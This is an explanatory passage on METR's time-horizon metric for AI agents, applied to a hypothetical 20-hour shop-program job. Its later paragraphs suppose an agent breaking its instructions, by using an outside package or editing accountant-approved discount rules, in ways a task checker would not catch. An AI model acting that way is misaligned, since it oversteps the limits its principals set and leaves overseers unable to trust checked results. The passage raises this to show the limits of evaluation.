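Agents now finish very long jobs, however their developers arrange the work. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures this with a "time horizon", the time a skilled human would need for a task that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If a programmer needed half an hour for each module, the shop program would be a 20-hour job, within reach of the best models.

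This is strong evidence that agents don't inevitably lose track of a long job. An agent can't finish 27 hours of work if it forgets requirements that the result depends on. If the work has as many independent checks as the shop program, an agent that succeeds in half its attempts must again pass each check about 99.7% of the time.

But a time horizon covers only the requirements that the task's checker tests. A checker that runs the finished shop would detect a mispriced mug, but it probably wouldn't detect that the agent had broken instructions by using an outside package or editing the discount rules that the accountant had approved. Summaries and briefs lose instructions of this kind most easily. The horizon is also measured in human time, so it doesn't indicate how many tokens the agent read, how often its harness compacted the history, or whether the agent had help from others. Half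 the attempts at the horizon fail, and the figure alone doesn't distinguish agents that broke a rule they had been given at the start from agents that wrote a faulty program.
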